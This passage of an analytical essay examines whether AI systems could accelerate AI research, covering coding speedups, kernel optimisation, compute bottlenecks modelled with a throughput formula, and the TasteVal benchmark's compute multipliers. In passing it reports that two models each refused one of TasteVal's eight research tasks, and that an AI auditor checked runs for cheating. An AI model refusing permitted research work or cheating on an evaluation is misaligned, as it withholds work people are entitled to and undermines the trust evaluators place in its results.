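These figures come from different workplaces and dates, so comparisons between rows are only rough. Later models may also help more than Mythos Preview did. Still, an eightfold increase in code is compatible with AI progress speeding up by about a fifth.

### How far saving people's time can go

AI has clearly made coding much faster, so the time-saving route passes the first part of the test from the previous section. By the Redwood estimate, this has sped up progress modestly so far. Amdahl's law is a reason to doubt that further improvements in coding will keep speeding up progress. The AI Futures Project likewise expects them to matter less and less as a company runs short of compute for experiments.

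Anthropic is more optimistic. It argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude can do the rest. If this is right, the maximum possible speedup is much larger than in the 100-hour project, where coding was only half the work. If people had to do only 5% of the original work and the rest took no time, labour could become 20 times as productive. By Redwood's formula, algorithmic progress would then be about five times as fast with the same experiment compute.

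If AI systems took over 95% of the work people do in AI research, the change would be enormous, and progress would accelerate while it was happening. But this assumes that AI can interpret results and design experiments, which takes much more than coding ability. Once people were doing only the remaining 5%, even better AI coders would add nothing. Saving people's time can therefore produce a large one-time speed-up, but it can't sustain acceleration on its own, so calling it "compounding" is misleading unless something else keeps improving.

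### Running more experiments on the same chips

Faster training code can help even when researchers have plenty of time. Much of the work of speeding it up is improving kernels, the pieces of code that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. Chips often sit idle waiting for data from memory, so a kernel that combines several steps before sending the results back to memory can run much faster while doing the same arithmetic.

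In the data-selection project, the researcher had 40 hours on one H100, which can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the training script used 10% of that capacity, a run of 10^17 operations would take 1,000 seconds, and the researcher could complete 144 runs. A script that used 40% would allow 576 runs, giving the laboratory four times as much useful experiment compute from the same chip.

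Better kernels let the same chips run more experiments, which could matter more than the time AI saves people. In Redwood's formula, doubling experiment compute makes algorithmic progress about 37% faster, compared with 27% for the estimated effect of all AI assistance on labour. Better kernels also speed up the final training run and inference (running a trained model). With faster inference, AI assistants need fewer chips, which leaves more for experiments.

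For over a year, Anthropic has tested how well each new model can speed up code. The model receives code that trains a small language model on a CPU, rather than on the specialised chips used for large models, and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark lists the average results in *Automating AI Research*. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast in November, Opus 4.6 30 times in February 2026, and Mythos Preview 52 times in April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

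The comparison between models is good evidence that AI systems have become much better at optimising code, since the task stayed the same. But Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Unless the new version avoids some of the calculation, a 52-fold speed-up means the original used at most about 2% of the processor's capacity. Engineers at AI companies have spent years tuning the code for their largest training runs, so that code may be closer to Cunningham and colleagues' example of a program at 50% efficiency.

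On the H100, the researcher could complete at most 1,440 runs in 40 hours without reducing the number of operations or using less precise arithmetic. Either change might alter the results, so someone would have to test it, and the work would start to look more like research than engineering. Cunningham and colleagues also list quickly diminishing returns to automated optimisation among the best evidence against acceleration. They say these diminishing returns are widely observed in practice.

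There is reason to expect more room for improvement than the 50% example suggests. Code for experiments is probably less well tuned than code for the final run, since a researcher who may abandon an idea next week has little reason to spend days making it fast. An AI system could optimise every experiment, including unusual model designs that nobody has written good kernels for. New hardware also creates new inefficiencies. Clark mentions efforts to have language models write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, and models that do this well could make a chip useful even if few human engineers know how to program it.

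How often new chips and model designs arrive depends mainly on chipmakers and researchers. Each new chip or design gives AI systems another limited set of improvements to find. If the systems find them all within a week instead of a year, the laboratory benefits sooner, but the chip's maximum speed stays the same.

Faster training code therefore does well on the second part of the test, because it adds to an input that laboratories lack. The evidence on the first part is strong for a small artificial task but weak for the code that companies actually use. Faster code fails the third part once it nears the hardware's limits, so its gain is also bounded. The possible gain depends on how much of their chips' capacity current experiments use, which laboratories could measure before and after an AI system rewrites the code.

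## Running experiments and the limit set by computing power

A laboratory needs chips to run an experiment, however quickly an AI system writes it. Experiment throughput (X) is the amount of experimentation a laboratory completes in a given time, and it depends on coding labour (L) and experiment compute (E). Better AI systems can multiply coding labour within months, but new chips and data centres take years. A common objection to self-sustaining acceleration is therefore that a compute shortage would stop it.

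### Launching, watching and stopping runs

Running experiments starts with deciding which jobs get the chips. A job that needs 1,000 chips can't start while only 900 are free. The laboratory can leave the 900 idle until another 100 become available, or give them to smaller jobs and make the large one wait longer. Once a job is running, someone has to watch it and decide whether it is worth finishing.

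Stopping runs early can save a lot of compute. Suppose the researcher in the data-selection project has 16 candidate filters. Testing them all in full takes 16 runs. Training on each selection for a quarter of a run, then finishing only the best four, takes the equivalent of seven full runs: four for the first stage and three for the second. But early results can mislead. The project's baseline repeats the Zulu text between four and five times, so a quarter of the way through, the model has seen most Zulu pages only once, and any harm from repetition would not show up yet.

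More chips also let a laboratory run experiments in parallel, which saves time but leaves fewer chances to learn between runs. At 1,000 seconds a run, one chip completes 144 runs in 40 hours, and the researcher can plan each run using all the earlier results. With 144 chips, every run would finish within 17 minutes, but the researcher would have to choose them all in advance. Twelve chips would finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes, in twelve batches of twelve, and the researcher could change the plan after each of the first eleven batches.

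Some runs take a long time no matter how many people or AI systems are waiting for the results. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. A laboratory can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but they think it is unclear how far this can go.

AI systems already run small experiments, as TasteVal's Coder does, and they can watch jobs all night. Forethought's interviews with researchers point to possible gains from removing subtle bugs and allocating resources better. If faulty and badly allocated runs waste a fifth of a laboratory's experiment compute, preventing all of that waste would raise useful compute by a quarter, a gain the laboratory can get only once.

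### How labour and compute combine

The AI Futures Project's model calculates throughput with this formula:

X = (αE^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), so the modellers' central value for ρ of −0.155 gives an elasticity of about 0.87. An elasticity below one makes labour and compute complements, though at 0.87 only mild ones. Redwood's formula in the previous section corresponds to ρ = 0, where enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, there is a ceiling on what labour can achieve.

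The model also applies diminishing returns to each input before combining them. It raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders count as ten times the labour. The power for experiment compute is 0.65.

Suppose α is 0.7 and both inputs start at 1. If raw coding labour rises a hundredfold, L becomes 10, and 10^−0.155 is about 0.70. Throughput is then (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.70)^(−6.45), or about 1.84 times its original level. With unlimited labour, the second term disappears and throughput is 0.7^(−6.45), or about 10 times its original level.

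Throughput approaches this ceiling very slowly as raw coding labour increases. A millionfold increase in labour multiplies throughput by only 4.1, and multiplying it by 5 would take about 29 million times as much labour. Ten times as much experiment compute would multiply throughput by 2.7 with no extra labour.

The ceiling depends heavily on α and ρ:

| α | ρ | Throughput with 100 times the raw coding labour | Throughput with unlimited labour |
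| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.155 | 2.9 times | 88 times |
| 0.7 | −0.155 | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 0.9 | −0.155 | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.9 times | 35 times |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |

Changing ρ from −0.1 to −0.3 cuts the ceiling by a factor of ten but barely affects the gain from a hundredfold increase in labour. Companies' experience with AI assistance so far therefore provides little evidence about the ceiling. The modellers' 90% interval for the ceiling runs from 2 to 201.

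Company spending gives a rough idea of α, because a company that uses its research budget efficiently spends more on inputs that contribute more. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending at frontier laboratories, so 0.7 is a reasonable illustrative value for α.

A weight like this could turn the acceleration in the earlier calculation, where progress became ten times faster after about 17 months, into a slowdown. That calculation assumed research effort grows in proportion to AI labour. If compute has two thirds of the weight and stays fixed, a 1% rise in labour increases research effort by only a third of 1%, even with ρ at zero. The core loop then contributes 0.47 instead of 1.40, and the total falls from 1.39 to 0.46. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would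 take 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time. If ρ were negative, the effect of each 1% rise in labour would also shrink as labour grew.

### Evidence on whether labour can replace compute

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from how AI companies responded to changing prices. If a company uses far more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, it can easily substitute compute for labor. They collected data on staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

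Two versions of the model gave opposite results. The first measured compute as the total calculation available for research and produced an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and produced an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

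The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times larger, an experiment of a given size costs a tenth as much, but one at the frontier costs ten times as much. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This suggests that compute is replacing other inputs if its price is measured per calculation, but that it is hard to do without if its price is measured per near-frontier experiment.

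The condition for acceleration depends on which version is right. If labour and compute are strong substitutes, the earlier condition applies and the core loop contributes in full. If they are complements, fixed compute eventually limits research effort, and acceleration requires self-feedback above one. Whitfill and Wu find self-feedback above one fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have produced an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

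The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the −0.10 depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. They warn that it could be "badly wrong". By the estimate in the first section, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, so the rest was about nine times training compute, not a third of it. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the elasticities, but a change in the ratio over time would.

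Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results, but one check, which calculates compute prices differently, lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below one and close to the AI Futures Project's 0.87. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. I would not put much weight on either number, but the disagreement between them shows that the important question is whether useful experiments have to get larger as the best models do.

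### Improvements that only pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of that gain by removing well-known improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed.

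Most individual changes, such as a different optimiser or a better way of encoding word order, saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, but the actual gain was 7.9 times because the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates added for improvements not tested in these experiments, the total gain that could be explained was less than 100 times at small scale.

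The rest seems to come mainly from improvements that help more as training runs grow, chiefly the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at about 10^22 operations, switching to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The trend among notable models had reached that level by 2023, though the largest runs that year used more. Correcting the balance between model size and training data saved another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain the researchers can explain, measured in logarithms so that successive savings add up.

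The study extrapolates a long way, from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, slightly fewer than the model in the data-selection project, to runs roughly 100,000 times larger. LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on Transformers. The study also includes no experiments on training data and covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

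If the pattern holds, it strengthens the compute objection, because small experiments may miss the most valuable discoveries. A new design could look mediocre in a tiny model, or even worse than the old one, and still be far better at full scale. A laboratory that tested ideas only on tiny models would discard such a design.

Part of the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency would also stop if training runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token. As training runs grow, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer because nobody has discovered anything new. A forecast would be much too high if it treated the 63% as the pace of discovery and assumed that growth would continue with a fixed stock of chips.

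### Getting more out of the same compute

One reply is that laboratories can learn about large models from small ones. Researchers already fit scaling laws, equations that predict a large model's loss from a series of smaller runs. If a company can extrapolate reliably from runs that use a thousandth of the compute of its largest, it can do a thousand informative experiments with the compute for one full-sized run. Chan and colleagues think AI researchers could plausibly find better ways to extrapolate, though they call the overall evidence on compute "mixed".

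Whitfill and Wu point out, however, that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs doesn't change the condition for acceleration. It multiplies the number of experiments by a constant, much as a coding tool multiplies the pace of research. To remove the limit, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, first from runs a thousandth of full size, then from runs a ten-thousandth of full size, and so on.

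Extrapolating from small experiments can also go badly wrong. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws that implied most extra compute should go into larger models and relatively little into more data. A DeepMind team found in 2022 that the two should grow equally. Later work traced the original error partly to the small size of the experiments. AI systems might have avoided some of the other mistakes, such as leaving out certain parameters when counting model size, but better analysis can't recover information that small runs don't contain.

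Another reply is that many improvements don't require large training runs. With more efficient code, laboratories can run more experiments on the same chips, up to the limits of the hardware. They can also improve an existing model through further training, or improve the software that lets it use tools. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute for initial training, although these models cost more to run. The history of initial training up to 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to where gains will come from next.

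Higher algorithmic efficiency does not clearly remove the compute limit by itself. It reduces the compute needed for experiments at last year's level of capability, but a company that uses the same efficiency to build a better model then needs to experiment on that model. If training compute and experiment compute both stay fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

The strongest reply, in my view, is that the throughput formula leaves out most of what good researchers contribute. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. In the worked example, cutting the number of coders to a tenth reduces throughput by only 31%. Both claims can be true if much of the slowdown would come from worse decisions about which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project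 accounts for this by multiplying throughput by research taste, so better choices can still speed up research when extra coding no longer does.

Finally, the world's total AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and revenue from more capable AI can pay for more chips. This growth makes a long stall less likely, but any acceleration that depended on new chips would be limited by how fast companies could make and install them.

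### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that further theory and statistics on the existing data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how budget size affects what they discover. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, compute would be less of a bottleneck than it seems. They also propose testing improvements found in small training runs at larger scales, and measuring the gains from better data separately from the gains from better algorithms.

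Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as compute. Assigning human teams at random is expensive, so they propose using AI labour as a cheaper substitute. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A survey like this could detect extreme complementarity, where doubling either input alone achieves almost nothing, but not the mild kind that the AI Futures Project assumes. In the worked example, doubling the number of coders raises throughput by 11% whether ρ is −0.155 or zero, although the ceiling is ten in the first case and infinite in the second. Having 10,000 times as many coders would raise throughput 2.9-fold in the first case and 4-fold in the second. No company could hire that many people for an experiment, but it might be able to run enough AI agents to get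 much closer to that number.

Testing whether small-scale results hold at the frontier is harder, because it takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill note that very few organisations have that much compute. Companies that have it could learn something from their existing records by comparing the predictions from their small experiments with how each change performed in the final model.

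## Designing experiments and interpreting results

The throughput formula measures how much experimentation a laboratory completes, while experimental taste determines how much it learns from each experiment. Forecasters used to set the value of taste in their models by judgement, but in October 2026 TasteVal, the benchmark behind the data-selection example, gave them a direct measurement.

### Why taste acts like extra compute

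A researcher with good experimental taste can save compute by stopping hopeless runs early and skipping experiments whose results are easy to predict. Interpreting results correctly also saves compute, because a wrong conclusion can waste several later runs. *TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to measure taste in language models, calls these skills tactical taste, distinguishes them from strategic taste in choosing problems, and describes taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier".

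A researcher who needs 20 runs instead of 40 saves as much GPU time as a chip twice as fast would, and also halves the coding. Doing 40 runs that are each half as long would save the same amount of compute but no coding. In the earlier worked example, where compute has a weight of 0.7, doubling experiment compute raises throughput by only 37%, whereas halving the number of experiments needed is as good as doubling throughput. TasteVal counts only GPU time, so it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of saving.

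### How TasteVal separates taste from coding

Most benchmarks of AI research score only the finished product, so a poor score may come from a bad idea or from buggy code. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores the parts separately on 461 tasks taken from published papers. The best agent met 18% of the criteria for design, 20% for implementation and 21% for conclusions. Among the tasks where the researchers executed the agent's code, it got every part right and produced code that ran only 0.5% of the time. The models in that study are long out of date. An AI judge also compared each design with the original paper's, so a different design that worked equally well could lose marks.

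TasteVal judges designs by their results. Each participant acts as the Researcher, and the Coder (always Claude Opus 4.8) isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. One AI monitor checks the Researcher's descriptions and another checks the Coder's reports, and each rejects anything that breaks the division of work. The Researcher sees each submission's score on a validation set, but the final score comes from a hidden test set.

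The eight tasks include selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences, and making models resist adversarial prompts. As in the example task, each run has 40 hours of GPU time on one H100 and must finish within 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature first, and did not allow AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the *expert baseline*. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 then attempted the tasks, six times each. An AI auditor checked every run for cheating and flagged none of the final submissions from the four strongest models.

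### The compute multiplier

The *compute multiplier* is the experiment compute the expert baseline uses to reach a score, divided by the compute a Researcher needs to reach the same score. If an expert uses all 40 GPU hours to reach a final score and a model passes that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

A weaker model may never reach the expert's final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long the model and the expert took to reach the final score of whichever run did worse. If a model's final score after 40 hours is one that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They take the geometric mean of these ratios over runs and then over tasks.

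Comparing a model with an expert stops working when the model is far from expert level. An expert's first submission may beat everything an old model produces, and then the multiplier can't be used to tell a weak model from a much weaker one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references, GPT-4, the expert baseline and Claude Opus 5.0, and compare each model with the one closest to it in release date. They convert between neighbouring references using models that can be measured against both, so the newest models' multipliers are measured against Opus 5.0 and then converted into expert units.

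They also report the *performance multiplier*, which does not adjust for how much compute a run used. It is the final score on a scale where a deliberately simple submission gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
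| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard setup whose interval lies entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, as did Fable 5.1, but scoring all the models on the other seven gives Opus 5.5 almost the same multiplier, 2.25. The intervals are wide mainly because results differ so much between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure because all the models attempted nearly the same tasks.

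### Why efficiency grew faster than final scores

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no clear acceleration.

Both trends can be true because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 GPU hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, so each doubling of compute adds 0.1. A model that finishes at 0.8 has a compute multiplier of 0.25, and one that finishes at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is only 25% higher, but its multiplier is four times as high. In the actual results, Opus 5.5's final score is about 3% higher than Opus 5.0's, while its compute multiplier is 78% higher.

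The shape of this curve could also explain part of the acceleration. If final scores double every 14.6 months, going from 0.3 to 0.4 takes about six months, while going from 0.9 to 1.0 takes about two. On the imaginary expert's curve, each of these steps doubles the compute multiplier. The multiplier's doubling time would shrink from about six months to about two even though final scores kept growing at the same percentage rate.

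Models' behaviour also seems to have changed. Older models such as o1 often got a first solution working and then did little more than adjust its settings. GPT-5 improved its chosen submission after the thirtieth GPU hour in only 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1.

Jaffe and Sherburn still find the faster trend when they leave out groups of models, alter the references or fit different curves, with typical doubling times of 2.5 to 3.0 months in each case. But the period since December 2025 covers only about three doublings.

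The compute multiplier is the more relevant measure for a laboratory that is short of chips, because it measures how much compute better judgement can replace. But where the curve is flat, that compute would not have improved results much, so a multiplier of 2.3 does not mean 2.3 times as much progress. The best model's final results are only 14% better than the best expert's on this scale.

### How far the result applies to real laboratories

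TasteVal's participants get an accurate score within minutes, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation scores on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The interval for Opus 5.0 runs from 19% to 104% of its original multiplier. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the experts could see the scores as they worked and might have done worse without them. Both models lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that growth would be slower on such tasks, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it expected in the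 hidden test set, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly.

TasteVal is also limited in scale. Everything runs on one H100, so a Researcher never has to judge which improvements will still help in a training run thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the biggest historical gains mostly appeared at large scale. If they are right, that judgement may be the most valuable part of experimental taste. The tasks also reward skilful use of known methods, and none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component.

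The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means getting the same result on the same chip in half the time, not needing half as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn think multipliers for the parallel work that large laboratories do probably grow even faster, but have not measured those multipliers.

The expert baseline is strong in that it uses the best of about three human attempts on each task, while a model's result averages six. But three experts working for a few days may not include anyone as good as the leading specialist at an AI company. Jaffe and Sherburn also treat the human results as fixed when they calculate their intervals, so the range from 1.15 to 4.37 does not account for chance in which experts they recruited and how well those experts did.

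Some of the experts' effort probably went into learning the system. In the best human runs, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposed experiments, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. About three quarters of all rejections of the experts' proposals were for missing details, and they became much rarer as the experts gained experience. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, so the rejections should not have affected the multiplier much.

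An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including GPU time at $2.50 per hour, while a human run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Spending the difference on 30 more attempts would make little sense for a laboratory that is short of chips, because each attempt uses another 40 GPU hours. Extra thinking is a better use of the money because it doesn't occupy the experiment's chip, although it does need chips elsewhere. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest.

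Because the tasks are secret, outsiders can't easily check the results, and nobody seems to have published a replication. Three members of the AI Futures Project, whose forecast depends heavily on how fast research taste improves, helped design the evaluation. A replication by an independent group with its own tasks and experts would be the best test of both the 2.3 figure and the three-month doubling time.

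### Telling a real effect from noise

TasteVal gives design and interpretation a single combined score, so its evidence about interpretation comes mainly from the transcripts. In those Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement from a single experiment that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that controls the chance elements of training.

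This mistake gets worse as a researcher tries more ideas. Suppose the loss in the data-selection project varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a researcher tests 20 filters that all do nothing. The best of them will look about 0.019 better than the average filter. A researcher who doesn't know how large the chance variation is may adopt that filter and build on it. Four repeats of the baseline, at 1,000 seconds each, would have given a rough estimate of the variation and taken just over one of the 40 GPU hours.

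People also learned from experiments in smaller steps, typically changing one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through. In the best human runs, experts proposed 49 experiments on average and cancelled 5.4, while Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled 0.6. Changing several things at once can save time, but makes it harder to tell which change helped.

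The best models can be worse than the experts at judging significance and still beat them on compute because TasteVal limits the damage from a false conclusion. Its designers deliberately chose scoring with little noise, and a Researcher who follows a useless lead wastes some GPU time but can return to an earlier submission. In a laboratory, other teams may build on a false finding for months before anyone repeats the original experiment. The models' weakness is therefore likely to do more harm in a laboratory than in TasteVal, especially when training runs are too expensive to repeat.

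The weakness may be partly habit. In one variant, Opus 5.0 could not wait idly for an experiment to finish until it had written 200,000 tokens of thinking and other output. Under this rule, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed results that would make it cancel a run. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

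### Predicting results without running the experiment

A researcher who could predict every result would need no experiments, and even imperfect predictions help decide which experiments to run first. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) describes an early test of whether models can make such predictions. Given descriptions of two competing ideas from a published paper, a model had to choose the one that had done better on a set of benchmarks. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding related papers chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

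On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4%), while groups of five experts voting together got 22 (48.9%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after scoring, raises the experts' total to 27. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each answer. The result shows that expert intuition about papers is surprisingly poor, but 45 pairs are too few to show that the system is much better than a good researcher. On 33 unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

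Poor expert predictions are also a reason to be cautious about benchmarks that treat expert opinion as the correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is one such benchmark. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of its pairs of safety research proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) extended the 2025 result to much smaller models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on similar pairs, and it scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. A variant scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set, but only 49% on benchmarks outside language processing. Random guessing would score 25%, because a model had to answer correctly with the two ideas in both orders. The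 variant's explanations were often superficial. For example, it claimed that one idea was more recent when neither description had a date.

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models predict how much 288 ideas would change scores in eight past data-science competitions. Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). The researchers calculated that running only its top-ranked idea would, on average, achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. But half of the ideas were meant to make the score worse. Researchers almost always propose ideas they hope will help, so the direction may be harder to predict in practice.

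Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. Some underestimation is appropriate when a forecaster is uncertain. One who can't tell good ideas from bad should predict the average for all of them, and one who can partly tell should still predict values closer to the average than the real outcomes. With an R² of 0.49, ideal predictions would average about 0.49 of the actual change, so Opus 5.5's predictions, at 0.61, are slightly too far from the average.

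In another test, Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58 of them. That supports TasteVal's assumption that one can judge a design separately from the code.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict experiment scores, using 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. Models saw a description of each experiment, along with earlier experiments and scores from the same run. The error measures how far each prediction was from the actual score, relative to how much scores had typically changed between experiments. Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an error of 0.608, and chance variation prevents any error below about 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. The error has fallen gradually since GPT-4 Turbo,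 so better prediction of scores does not obviously explain the sudden rise in compute multipliers.

Forecasts can also help after an experiment has started. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes TeaReader, a model trained on records of past training runs. On one collection of pretraining runs, its average error was 0.123, compared with 0.349 for fitting a standard curve. On reinforcement learning runs, it did worse than assuming the latest value would stay the same. The model in *MLE-World* (2026) is fast enough to screen many candidate programs before running them, but it is worst at predicting which ones will run out of time.

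Access to past results seems to improve predictions about experiments more than a better model does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested how closely models' predicted rankings of experiments matched the real ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It drew on 2,653 experiments that had used about 172,000 H100 hours. For experiments on one small language model, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the match from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it records of earlier experiments, still at low effort, improved the match to 0.89. Across 13 models, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them.

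An AI company's private records of experiments could therefore be a valuable source of research taste, though the company has to spend compute to create them. Records from a different setup can lead to wrong predictions. In one case, similar changes involving an optimiser had mostly helped elsewhere, but the target system already used that optimiser, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted this without any records, while a simple statistical method that relied on them did not.

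Wang and colleagues also tested whether better predictions lead to better research. They let an AI agent choose 24 experiments over several rounds, with a model predicting which would work. Starting with records from the same setup raised the best gain the agent found by 15.8%, while records from other setups raised it by 11.6%. Better predictions helped the agent choose among the proposed experiments, but it was still limited to those experiments.

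## Generating ideas and choosing problems

Someone has to decide that a problem is worth working on before anyone proposes ways to solve it. In the data-selection project, a language model could list a hundred filters within minutes, and researchers could test each one with a 17-minute training run. Choosing the best few to test takes judgement, but the results soon show whether the choice was good. The decision to work on multilingual text at all is much harder to check, because feedback is slow and researchers have no agreed score for comparing a better Zulu model with a cheaper English one.

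### Running ideas instead of judging them

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies led by Si, which found that language models' research ideas often look convincing but turn out to be ineffective when tried. In 2024, experts reviewed ideas from people and models in a blind comparison, and in the 2025 follow-up, human researchers carried ideas out.

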